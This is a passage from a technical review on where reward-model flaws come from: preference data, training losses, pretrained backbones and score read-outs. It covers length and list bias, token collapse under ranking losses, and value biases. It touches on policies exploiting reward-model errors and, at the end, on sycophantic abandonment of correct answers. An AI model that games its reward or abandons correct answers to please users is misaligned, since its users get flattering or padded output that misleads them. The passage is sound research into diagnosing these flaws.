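Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the pairs and ask when Bradley-Terry fits them. For a given prompt, let P(y, y′) be the probability that a pair in the dataset has y as the chosen response and y′ as the rejected one. Bradley-Terry can represent the preferences exactly if and only if there is a positive function h for which

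P(y, y′) / P(y′, y) = h(y) / h(y′)

for every pair that occurs. The score of y is then log h(y), plus any constant.

This condition holds automatically if the chosen and rejected responses come from two separate sources and are independent given the prompt. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among chosen responses to its frequency among rejected ones. Suppose 60 percent of chosen responses and 40 percent of rejected ones contain a list, and the responses differ in no other way. A list then scores ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 and plain text scores −0.405. Bradley-Terry fits these data perfectly, and the reward model is biased towards lists.

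A good fit is therefore not evidence that the reward model is free of flaws. Xing makes a similar point about annotators' default tastes. If annotators give every response in a familiar format a fixed bonus, the log-odds still add up to zero around every loop of comparisons, and the bonus becomes part of the score.

When no function h exists, training finds the closest Bradley-Terry approximation. Pukdee and colleagues show that the loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities, with more weight on pairs that occur more often. Even with unlimited data, the lowest average loss a Bradley-Terry model can reach for the five annotators is 0.560, compared with 0.449 for the model that predicts each pair separately.

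They checked the result on two sets of artificial preferences, one that fitted Bradley-Terry and one that did not. They built the second set so that its closest Bradley-Terry approximation had the same scores as the first. As the number of pairs grew from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached the same target in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the first set, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the second. This supports the theory, but the size of the remaining error depends on how they altered the preferences and may be quite different in real datasets.

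Pukdee and colleagues also warn about pairs in which the chosen response is an edited version of the rejected one, because the two responses then depend on each other. Many datasets meant to remove biases contain such pairs. But dependence is only a warning sign, since a pair of dependent responses can still satisfy the condition on h.

### Does the formula have to be true?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, without predicting accurate probabilities, and they propose simpler classifiers that aim for this directly. Suppose annotators' biases follow a normal distribution instead of a logistic one, and one response is better by one unit. People choose it 84 percent of the time, and fitting Bradley-Terry gives a gap of 1.67. Bradley-Terry distorts every gap in this case but keeps the order right. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that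 the order also matches average utility when the variation between annotators is the same for every response and independent between responses.

This is a good defence against the complaint that the sigmoid is the wrong curve. It does not fix the five-annotator example, where the two favourite responses are still ranked in the opposite order to the majority's preference.

Reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between scores, not just their order, because it maximises the average score. Suppose three responses score 3, 2 and 0. Always giving the middle one averages 2, while alternating between the best and the worst averages 1.5. If the best response scored 5 instead, the order would be the same, but alternating would average 2.5 and become the better choice.

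Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) offer another defence in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. In practice, usually only one person labels each pair. If one response wins all its comparisons in such a dataset, Bradley-Terry gives it the highest score, so the reward model does follow the labels. But a single label may not match the majority view. Suppose three random members of the group of five each label one of the three pairs. A then comes first 30 percent of the time and B 40 percent. In the remaining 30 percent, the labels form a cycle and all three responses tie.

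When several people label each pair, Xiao and colleagues suggest training on the majority's choice instead of the individual labels. A then comes first in the five-annotator example, because it wins both comparisons. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proves that a loss based on majorities follows the majority order when that order is consistent, for almost any choice of loss function. However, this approach treats a 60 percent majority the same as a unanimous one, so it discards some of the little information the labels had about how strongly people feel.

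## Which flaws go away when the loss is changed?

Few experiments change the loss while holding the data and backbone fixed, and the best-known ones measure overall accuracy instead of a particular flaw such as length bias.

### Ratings against choices

Regression reward models are usually trained on ratings and Bradley-Terry models on choices, so comparing the two losses usually means comparing two kinds of data as well. To reduce this problem, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected both kinds of label for the same prompts and responses. Annotators rated each response for helpfulness and four other attributes, then chose the better of the two and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better.

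The team trained every model on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Besides the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, they tried two versions that use the strength of the preference, m, which is 1, 2 or 3:

margin loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

scaled loss = −m log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The table gives scores on RewardBench and on three of its four categories.

| Loss | Overall | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
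|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between regression and Bradley-Terry matters little, as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels. The margin and scaled losses give the fairest comparison, because they use the same pairs and strengths. Their scores differ by 1.2 points. Sampling error is about half a point for each overall score, and the team picked each model's checkpoint by its RewardBench score, so even this difference is uncertain.

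The scaled loss also shows that the same change can sometimes be described as a change to either the data or the objective. Multiplying a pair's loss by 3 has the same effect as including the pair three times in the dataset.

The regression and Bradley-Terry models differ in more than the loss. For Bradley-Terry only, the team dropped the 22 percent of pairs in which the annotators' average preference rounded to zero. The team also trained the regression model for two passes through its data and the Bradley-Terry model for one. The labels contain different information too. In 45.5 percent of pairs where both responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them.

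The team measured how much the labels matter by converting the ratings into choices. A scaled Bradley-Terry model that started from the regression model scored 92.9 with the converted ratings and 93.7 with the real choices. This 0.8-point difference comes from the labels and is larger than the 0.3-point difference between regression and scaled Bradley-Terry.

None of these scores measures a specific flaw, and the data would be poorly suited to comparing length bias. The instructions told annotators to choose the shorter of two responses if they tied in every other way, which doesn't apply when someone rates a single response. If the Bradley-Terry models had less length bias, either this instruction or the loss could be the reason.

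Regression fixes one weakness, the arbitrary scale of Bradley-Terry scores. The best Bradley-Terry model's scores on RewardBench responses ranged from −33.5 to 2.65. The regression scores mostly stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so developers can discard bad answers by setting a fixed threshold. But this improvement requires ratings as well as a new loss.

### The same comparison on 40 backbones

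Ahrabian and colleagues repeated the comparison on 40 backbones with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters. Regression scored higher than Bradley-Terry on RewardBench with 37 of them. Its average score was about 76, compared with 63 for Bradley-Terry.

No single backbone can explain such a consistent gap, but all 40 repetitions of the experiment had the same confounds. The Bradley-Terry data again left out the ties, and the regression models again made two passes through their data while the Bradley-Terry models made one. With batches of 64, one pass through 6,766 pairs takes about 106 weight updates and two passes through roughly 20,000 rated responses take about 625, so the regression models had around six times as many updates.

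Training the Bradley-Terry models for longer might not have helped, since Wang and colleagues at Nvidia found that such models overfitted after one pass through the data. Ahrabian and colleagues also report more overfitting and instability with Bradley-Terry. Fourteen of their 40 Bradley-Terry models scored below 60, where guessing would score 50. These results suggest that small backbones are hard to train with this loss on a small dataset. They provide little evidence about which preferences a model learns from the loss when training works.

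Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that the gap shrinks with stronger backbones, which would explain the near-tie at 70 billion parameters. Their results support this only weakly. They name Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B as examples, but their gaps are 10.4 and 15.8 points, and the average gap is 13.1.

### Predicting wins instead of comparing scores

Sun and colleagues controlled the data and backbone more tightly when they tested classification as an alternative to Bradley-Terry. Their classifier looks at one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. For each pair, the loss is

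−log σ(r_chosen) − log σ(−r_rejected).

Both losses used the same preference labels, which an existing reward model supplied with a controlled rate of error. The team converted each prompt and response into a fixed vector and trained small networks on these vectors, so the backbone's weights never changed. To test a trained model, the team generated 500 responses to each prompt, took the one the model scored highest, and measured that response's quality with the reward model that had supplied the labels.

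Classification usually did better than Bradley-Terry across six language models and two datasets, with five seeds each, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10 percent of the labels were wrong. The effect of the loss therefore depends on the quality of the data, and either loss could have done better in an experiment at a single error rate.

This experiment also measured only overall quality. The earlier 60/40 example suggests that classification would not remove a length bias. Suppose all the long responses have one length and all the short ones another. The classifier scores the long ones at ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 and the short ones at −0.405, a gap of 0.811. This is twice the Bradley-Terry gap, but the quality gap in the 90/10 pairs also doubles, from 2.197 to 4.394. The length gap is still 18 percent of the quality gap, and the classifier still ranks the longer response first every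 time.

### Pairs that are far apart get larger updates

Two losses with the same minimum can still produce different reward models, because training usually stops before reaching it and the loss affects which pairs change the weights most. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault of this kind in Bradley-Terry training.

A scalar head computes a score as r = w · h + b, where h is the hidden state at the end of the response, and w and b are learned. For one pair, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to w has size

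(1 − p) × ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖,

where p is the predicted probability of the right choice. The factor 1 − p is the prediction error, which ought to determine the size of the update. The other factor is the distance between the two hidden states, and it has nothing to do with whether the model is right.

Suppose a reward model ranks two pairs wrongly, with a score difference of −0.5 in each, so the error is 0.622 for both. If the hidden states are 10 units apart in one pair and 1 unit apart in the other, the gradients are 6.22 and 0.622. The effect of a change to w on the score gap also scales with this distance, so one step of plain gradient descent moves the gap 100 times as far in the distant pair.

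A refusal and a harmful answer are usually far apart, while two programs that differ by one logical error are close together. On RewardBench, Xie and colleagues found the smallest distances and the smallest gradients in the Reasoning category. They also grouped pairs with nearly equal score differences and found that the gradient still grew with distance within each group. This matters because their derivation gives only an upper limit for the gradient on the backbone's weights.

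Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the running average distance divided by the pair's own distance. In the example above, this makes the gradients on w equal, and the score gap in the distant pair moves 10 times as far as in the close pair, instead of 100 times. The team trained Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on two datasets, including Skywork v0.2. NormBT consistently improved accuracy, with gains of over 5 percent on Reasoning.

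Since the data and backbones stayed the same, the objective is a cause of the weakness on subtle pairs. A hinge loss would have the same problem as the Bradley-Terry loss, because the distance between the two responses' representations appears in the gradient of any loss that depends on the difference between two scores from a linear head. With unlimited training and a flexible enough network, this weakness should disappear, but the ranking by Borda count would remain because it is a property of the loss's minimum.

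NormBT might also reduce length bias. If a long answer and a short one tend to have hidden states that are far apart, ordinary training gives extra weight to pairs that differ in length. This would fit Singhal and colleagues' suggestion that a small set of easy pairs teaches a model to rely on length. Measuring length bias on counterfactual pairs with and without NormBT would test whether it helps.

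### Hidden states that grow apart in size

The Bradley-Terry loss on a correctly ordered pair keeps falling as the score gap widens. Training can widen the gap by making the hidden states longer without changing their direction. If both hidden states double in length, a gap of 3 becomes 6 and the loss falls from 0.049 to 0.002, although the model has learned nothing new about the responses. An unfamiliar response with a very long hidden state can then get an extreme score.

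Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, identify the growing spread of these lengths as the main reason Bradley-Terry reward models do badly on unfamiliar inputs. They add a regulariser that pulls the sum of the scores in each training batch towards zero, which discourages extreme scores. The regulariser improved accuracy on difficult preference comparisons by more than 5 percent when used with good data and 8-billion-parameter backbones. Language models trained against the resulting reward models wrote answers that were 40 percent shorter on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, and their win rate rose by 7 percent. Shorter answers suggest less length bias in the reward model, but they do not measure it directly.

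### A shift that the loss hardly registers

The most complete case for blaming the objective concerns language models trained directly on preferences, without a separate scalar reward model. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model as an implicit reward model, scoring each response by the average log-probability of its tokens. Its main loss extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to ranked lists.

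Llama 2 7B was first trained on 5,383 lists of four driving decisions, ranked by how severe the physical consequences would be. It then gave the best response the highest score on 99.5 percent of 600 new lists. But when it was asked to write, 96 percent of its outputs were degenerate, and almost all of them repeated the meaningless fragment "textt".

The team repeated the training on 17 backbones, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and 14 of them collapsed. Twelve settled on a single token, while Qwen 2.5 14B and Gemma 2 9B cycled through forms of "collision" or "crash". Two of the three that did not collapse had only half as much training as the longest runs. Some of the 14 collapses were mild. Llama 3.1 8B met the team's definition of collapse because one token gained most of the probability that training had removed from others, but only 18 percent of its outputs were degenerate.

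Li and colleagues traced the collapse to the final hidden states. Training shifts all of these by roughly the same vector, regardless of the prompt, the position in the text, or whether the response was chosen or rejected. This shift changes both scores by nearly the same amount, so it almost cancels out in the score difference that the loss depends on. When the team added the vector to the original Llama 2 model, the average log-probability per token fell by 65.1 for the best driving responses and by 65.2 for the others.

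The shift affects which words the model produces. A language model's output layer compares the hidden state with a stored vector for each token, so a shift raises the probability of tokens whose vectors point the same way. Once the shift raises a token's score by more than the top token's lead over it in the original model, that token can become the most likely one.

A scalar reward model has no vocabulary, so it can't collapse like this. The same shift would only add a constant to every score, which doesn't change the rankings.

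### Changing the loss

The 17 backbones shared both their lists and their loss, so Li and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B with several losses on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. SimPO also averages over tokens but uses a much larger scaling factor. Standard DPO sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens and compares the total with the total from a frozen copy of the model. The table gives the percentage of degenerate outputs.

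| Loss | Usual training | Three times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 99 | not reported |
| Per-token ranking with a frozen copy | 99 | 99 |
| SimPO | 0.7 | 28 |
| SimPO, training all weights | 0.7 | 80 |
| Standard DPO | 3 | 1 |

The collapse happened on UltraFeedback too, so it does not depend on the driving lists. Standard DPO avoided it, but not because of its frozen copy, since adding one to the per-token loss made no difference.

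Li and colleagues explain the results by how large a score gap each loss requires. The slope of the loss becomes negligible once the scaled gap reaches about 5. The per-token loss multiplies the gap by 0.12, so the average log-probabilities per token have to differ by 5/0.12, or about 42. DPO multiplies the total gap by 0.1, and the responses average 182 tokens, so a difference of 5/(0.1 × 182), or about 0.3 per token, is enough. For SimPO, the required difference is 2.4 per token.

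The size of the gap can't be the whole explanation. The team also ran DPO with multipliers as low as 0.0003, which by the same formula corresponds to a gap of about 92 per token. Even then, the shift was never strong enough to lift one token above the original model's first choices. Averaging over tokens seems to matter too.

Changing the loss can also replace one flaw with another, as happened with SimPO. After the usual amount of training, the SimPO model's outputs rarely repeated themselves, but they were often strings of unrelated words. A Skywork reward model scored them above the original model's outputs only 7 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for DPO. Ranking accuracy would not have revealed this. Across 17 runs on UltraFeedback, models that ranked new responses more accurately tended to write worse ones, with a rank correlation of −0.78.

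### Testing the mechanism

DPO may have avoided the collapse by learning less. It ordered 63 percent of new UltraFeedback pairs correctly, compared with 60 percent for the untrained model and 68 percent for the per-token loss. Li and colleagues manipulated the shift directly to show that it was responsible.

Adding the shift to a model that had never had preference training made one token dominate the output on every test prompt. Random vectors of the same length had no such effect. Subtracting half of the shift's effect on a collapsed model's output reduced degenerate outputs from 100 percent to zero on 60 prompts.

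These two experiments show that the shift causes the collapse, but not that the loss makes the shift harmful. To test this, the team changed the loss so that it no longer rewarded the model for lowering rejected responses through the shift. In the main setting, with Llama 2 7B and the driving lists, the collapse did not happen. The shift remained almost as large, but it no longer favoured a single token.

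The change did not make the model write well in general. On UltraFeedback, the Skywork reward model scored the changed model's outputs above the original model's only 20 percent of the time. The full remedy also penalises the shift and rewards the model for giving the chosen response a high probability. That reward alone brought the figure to 64 percent, and the full remedy brought it to 65.

On the driving lists, penalising the shift clearly helped. With only the reward for likely chosen responses, one token gained 71 percent of the probability that training had removed from others. With the full remedy, an ordinary token gained 20 percent. The model still ordered 95 percent of new pairs correctly, compared with 97 percent, so it did not avoid the collapse by failing to learn.

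### Why the three kinds of evidence belong together

In the five-model example, the invented probabilities after replication were 0.61 for the data, 0.36 for the objective and 0.03 for the individual backbone. Suppose the flaw then disappears under a new loss. The chance of this might be 0.8 if the objective is the source, and as high as 0.5 if it isn't, because a model trained with the new loss may just learn less. The probability that the objective is the source then rises only to 0.48, still slightly below the 0.50 for the data.

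Suppose we return to the original loss and change only the part we suspect, and the flaw disappears while the model still learns its preferences. If the chance of this result is 0.8 when the objective is the source and 0.1 otherwise, the probability that the objective is the source rises to 0.88. Many flaws would remain after this change. For example, seven preference objectives all pass on sycophancy from the data, so sycophancy would remain after changing the loss, which would count against the objective as its source.

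*ECHO* gives strong evidence that the per-token loss is at fault, but the other factors still matter. Li and colleagues tested standard DPO only on Llama 2 7B. Ordinary fine-tuning on the best driving responses, with no ranking loss, also produced a shared shift, although it was too weak to favour any one token. Llama 3.2 3B never collapsed, even after six times the usual training with the same loss and data. In its output layer, the longest vectors belong to common pieces of words, whereas in most of the other models they belong to rare tokens.

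## When does the flaw come from the pretrained model or from how the score is read out?

Llama 3.2 3B never collapsed under a loss and dataset that made 14 of 17 backbones collapse, so whether a flaw appears can depend on the backbone. For a reward model, the backbone matters most where the preference data do not determine the score.

### Many models fit the same preferences

Suppose that in every training pair, one response is one unit more accurate and one unit more confident than the other, and people choose it 90 percent of the time. A simple reward model scores each response as a × accuracy + c × confidence. The score gap is then a + c, and the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when a + c = ln 9 ≈ 2.197. Any a and c with that sum fit the data equally well.

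The starting weights determine which of these solutions training reaches. Both weights have the same gradient, so they move by the same amount and the difference a − c never changes.

| Starting weights (a, c) | Weights after training | Accurate, tentative answer minus inaccurate, confident one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0 | 1.35, 0.85 | +0.5 |
| 0, 0.5 | 0.85, 1.35 | −0.5 |

The two models make the same predictions on the training pairs but different ones when an accurate, tentative answer is paired with an inaccurate, confident one. More training pairs of the same kind would not help, but pairs in which one answer is more accurate and the other more confident would. Adding weight decay to the objective would also help, because it slowly shrinks a − c towards zero. The starting weights are therefore only one cause of the second model's flaw, along with the data and the objective.

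*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. It contrasts this with structural failures, in which learning the wrong behaviour improves performance on the training data. Models trained in the same way should all share a structural failure, whereas a failure caused by underspecification varies between them.

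This suggests repeating the training with different random seeds, including the pretraining seed, to see whether the flaw varies. Changing only the seed for reward training can miss this variation, because the runs usually start from the same pretrained weights and differ only in the data order and the small scalar head. In the example above, every run that starts from (0, 0.5) ends with the same flaw, even though the data do not determine whether the model has it.

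### Changing only the pretraining seed

D'Amour and colleagues ran this test on BERT, an older language model from Google. They pretrained it five times on the same text with different seeds, then fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The ratings from all 100 models correlated about equally well with human ratings, at 0.87 to 0.90.

They then tested for gender stereotypes by checking, for example, whether a model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. The correlation between the difference in the two similarity ratings and the share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. In a second task, which involved working out what a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0 and 96.5 percent while the corresponding correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Models with the same pretraining seed tended to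 give similar results, especially in the second task. Accuracy was not clearly related to stereotyping, so choosing the most accurate model would not have avoided the problem.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, did the same for reward models. They pretrained the language model T5 with five seeds at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The seed controlled both the starting weights and which part of a shared text collection the model saw. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model with five more seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

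The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out preferences. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4 percent with a standard deviation of 0.8. But when each model picked the best of 16 new responses, two models with different pretraining seeds chose differently more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining seed agreed more often. Training a language model against one of the reward models increased disagreement further, because the language model's outputs moved away from the preference data.

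If different reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of the mistakes. In one test, the highest-scoring of many candidate summaries beat an ordinary output 85.3 percent of the time when a single reward model scored them, 87.3 percent with the average of five models that differed in fine-tuning seed, and 90 percent with the average of five that differed in pretraining seed. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of their errors.

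Averaging did not remove errors that most or all of the reward models shared. In the chatbot task, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected responses in the data were lists. After reinforcement learning, lists made up roughly half of the outputs with three of the five reward models and with the average of all five. In the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length, although preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models extrapolate the same way once outputs are far from the training data.

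The shared errors therefore do not depend on a single pretraining seed, but they could come from anything the five models had in common: the T5 design, the text collection, the preference data or the loss. In another task, reward models with the same T5 backbones learned to judge whether a summary was factually consistent with its source, and reinforcement learning made summaries shorter instead of longer. The backbones therefore do not determine the direction of the length effect. Both the data and the objective differed between the two tasks, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

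### Freedom and love

Llama and Gemma differ in far more than their random seed. Christian and colleagues compared ten public reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, by having each one score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing.

The words came from dictionaries that psychologists had built to measure values in text. One dictionary covers agency, or the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, or relationships with others ("love", "friends"). When words were scored as the greatest thing, Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma ones did, and Gemma models ranked communion words higher. These differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Both groups still had more communion than agency words among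 their ten top-scoring tokens. Gemma models averaged five about communion and none about agency, while Llama models averaged 3.67 and 2.33.

For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The reversal matters because a model might give some words high scores whatever the question. In a second dictionary, of moral terms, Llama models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma models did for both the greatest and the worst thing, so this difference may have little to do with valuing authority. Of the five categories in that dictionary, only words about care clearly reversed.

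Comparing the ten public models doesn't isolate the effect of the backbone, because the models also differ in size and training method. Three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion parameters, and none of the Llama models has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore examined the backbones before any reward training, and then trained their own reward models.

The split found in the reward models also appears in the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same questions. Both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions with pretraining only showed it, so the difference existed before anyone trained these models on instructions or preferences.

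They also searched the whole shared vocabulary, to avoid depending on a chosen list of words. To measure how much more one model favours a word than the other, they multiplied log q − log p by the average of p and q, where p and q are the two models' probabilities for the word. The log difference alone gives far too much weight to words that neither model would ever use. It is 6.9 when p is one in a billion and q is one in a million, but only 1.1 when p is 0.2 and q is 0.6. Multiplying by the average changes these values to 0.0000035 and 0.44.

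As a check, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and the measure recovered all ten. When they compared the original Gemma with Llama, Llama most favoured "Freedom" and Gemma, apart from a formatting symbol, most favoured "Love". Freedom scored above Love in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with size, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke of one small model.

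Developers building a standard reward model replace the layer that produces these probabilities with a scalar head, so the probabilities do not pass into it directly. The bias presumably persists in the hidden states that the head takes as input, but nobody has traced how.

The team trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same Bradley-Terry loss, data and settings. On the 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first 4,000 of about 9,600 steps, as the Gemma model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama model raised its scores for communion words such as "families". The rankings then settled, but a gap remained.

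Only the backbone changed, so it is a cause of the difference. Whether the difference is a flaw depends on the target. Preference data contain few one-word answers naming the greatest thing in the world, so the data may not determine a ranking of such answers, as in the example with accuracy and confidence. But if the data determine a ranking, at most one of the two models can have learned it.

### How much preference data removes the difference?

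Christian and colleagues repeated the training on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from another collection, Unified Feedback. The source of the data made little difference, but more pairs narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to close most of it.

That figure is only a rough guide. Every run made two passes through its data, so the run with the largest set also had about eight times as many training steps as the run with the smallest. The Skywork run suggests that extra steps alone do not close the gap, since its rankings stopped changing a third of the way through training. All the runs also used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and may preserve more of the backbone's bias than full training would.

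The figure also doesn't apply to other backbones. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma one. Its preference did not weaken during training on Skywork and may have grown, and its gap with the other two remained after about 100,000 pairs. Perhaps more data would close the gap, but the starting weights evidently affect how much is needed.

The public GRM reward models still had a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs, but their regulariser may have preserved it. GRM training also keeps the layer that predicts the next token, and it used a different mixture of datasets and then Skywork. So the gap is only suggestive evidence that the backbone's influence lasts.

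Training Llama and Gemma on the same 630,000 pairs, each with and without the regulariser, would separate these explanations. If the gap closed only without the regulariser, the lasting difference would come from an interaction between the backbone and the objective.

### Accuracy varies with the backbone too

Ahrabian and colleagues compared 40 backbones and tuned the learning rate separately for each, so that settings chosen for one backbone didn't lower another's score. With the Bradley-Terry loss, RewardBench scores ranged from 54.5 for Mistral 7B v0.3 to 76.1 for Qwen 2.5 7B, which is almost the same size. Replacing a Llama 3 backbone with the best alternative of similar size improved the score by 3 to 14 percent, although half of the top 30 models on the leaderboard at the time used Llama 3.

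The spread shows that the choice of backbone has a large effect. It doesn't show that weak backbones have a particular bias, because many of the low scores probably reflect failed training. The ranking also depends on the rest of the recipe. Falcon3 10B scored only 57.7 with Bradley-Terry but 85.9 with regression on ratings, the third-highest regression score of the 40. Someone who tried only Bradley-Terry could easily have blamed the backbone for a weakness that it doesn't show with regression.

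### Two scores from the same language model

The model class also includes the read-out. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, kept the data, the Bradley-Terry loss and the starting language model the same and changed only how they obtained the score. An explicit reward model uses a scalar head on the hidden state at the end of the response. An implicit reward model uses the probability that the language model gives to the whole response:

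r = β log(π(response) / π_ref(response)),

where π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the original and β is a fixed multiplier.

Earlier studies had found that implicit reward models usually rank new responses less accurately. Razin and colleagues explain this by working out how one training step on a pair changes the score of a response outside the training data. To simplify the mathematics, they hold the hidden states fixed and train only the final layer.

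For an explicit reward model, the change is proportional to

h_new · (h_chosen − h_rejected).

The new response's score rises if its hidden state is more similar to the chosen response's than to the rejected one's. Hidden states capture much of a response's meaning, so the score of a paraphrase of the chosen response usually rises too, even if the two share no words.

An implicit reward model learns about particular tokens. Suppose the chosen answer is "yes" and the rejected one is "no". The loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities, and every other word cancels out. Training therefore changes only the output layer's vectors for "yes" and "no". The rewards for "agree" and "disagree" start equal and stay equal throughout training, so the model ranks them no better than chance. Razin and colleagues prove that this happens for all unseen one-token answers under these assumptions.

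Longer answers can do worse than guessing, because raising the probability of one word takes probability away from others that fit in the same place. Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of 0.5 at some position, "support" 0.4 and a third, unrelated word 0.1. If "agree" occurs in the chosen response, its effect on a word in the same position of a new response is proportional to

1 (if the words match) − P(new word) − P("agree") + the sum of the squared probabilities.

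The last term is 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42, which gives +0.42 for "agree", −0.18 for the unrelated word and −0.48 for "support". The near-synonym "support" loses the most because it was the most likely alternative. Words in the rejected response have the opposite effect, so training can raise the reward of paraphrases of bad answers.

### Testing the explanation

The team first trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, using four hand-written responses that agreed and four that disagreed. They used four small language models and trained all the weights, so the hidden states could change. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2 percent of the time, almost always preferring disagreement.

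The gap was smaller with more realistic data. The team trained six backbones with 1 to 8 billion parameters on either chat data from UltraFeedback or maths problems. The table gives average accuracy in percent. "New wording" means paraphrases and translations for the chat models and a different maths benchmark for the maths models.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
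| Chat | Same kind | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | New wording | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | New subject (maths and code) | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Maths | Same kind | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Maths | New wording | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths | New subject (chat and code) | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The read-out is therefore a cause of sensitivity to wording. The maths results are especially clear, because the two kinds of model did equally well on familiar problems and then differed by 47 points. But implicit reward models are not worse at everything, since they did 10 points better on maths and code after training on chat. The token-based explanation does not account for this advantage.

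A rival explanation is that an implicit reward model must learn a harder task. To raise the reward of a correct answer, it must make that answer more probable, so it seems to need to learn to produce correct answers as well as recognise them. For many problems, producing an answer is much harder than checking one.

Razin and colleagues reject this explanation because the reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed relative to the original model. The model can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin of δ without multiplying the probability of correct answers by more than e^(δ/β). With a margin of 1 and β = 0.1, that is a factor of about 22,000. If correct answers started with a total probability of 10⁻²⁰, they would end below 10⁻¹⁵, and the model would still almost never produce one.

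They confirmed this with a puzzle in which the answer is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. The implicit reward model told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3 percent of the time, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0 percent, yet it generated no correct routes. Having to generate answers therefore cannot be a general reason why implicit reward models rank them poorly.

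Two smaller differences between implicit and explicit models could also have contributed to the gap. An implicit score depends on the hidden states throughout the response, not just the last one, and it subtracts the frozen copy's log-probability. The team trained explicit models on all the hidden states and implicit models without the frozen copy, and found that neither difference explained the gap.

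These experiments also show a limit of most comparisons between backbones. If every reward model in a comparison has a scalar head, a flaw that appears in all of them could come from the head.

### When a backbone's flaw is a data flaw

Tracing a flaw to the backbone doesn't explain how the backbone acquired it. Llama may favour freedom over love because of its pretraining text. The source would then still be data, but from an earlier stage of training. The probabilities that Christian and colleagues measured are consistent with this, but Llama and Gemma also differ in other ways that could explain the preference.

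Ahrabian and colleagues offer some indirect evidence about pretraining text. They measured the probability each backbone assigned to a million documents, including code, books and Wikipedia articles, as a rough sign of what it was pretrained on. Adding these measurements to a formula that predicts RewardBench scores cut the formula's average error from 3.2 to 1.7 points. However, a better language model also assigns higher probability to most text, so the measurements may partly reflect general ability.

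Later stages of training add more data. A reward model built on the first fine-tuned version of Tulu 3 scored 84.2. The score was 81.6 for one built on the version after preference training, and 80.2 for one built on the version after subsequent reinforcement learning. All three share an architecture and original pretraining.

A direct test would pretrain one architecture on two different text collections, then train reward models from both with the same preferences and loss. If the flaw differed between them, the pretraining text would be a cause. The test would need several pretraining seeds for each collection, because the T5 reward models disagreed even when they were pretrained on text from the same collection.

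## Can a flaw need both the data and the objective? The case of sycophancy

Sycophantic agreement is a form of sycophancy in which a language model answers a question correctly and then abandons the answer because the user objects. In at least this form, the preference data and the objective both affect the size of the flaw, and each seems to increase the other's effect.

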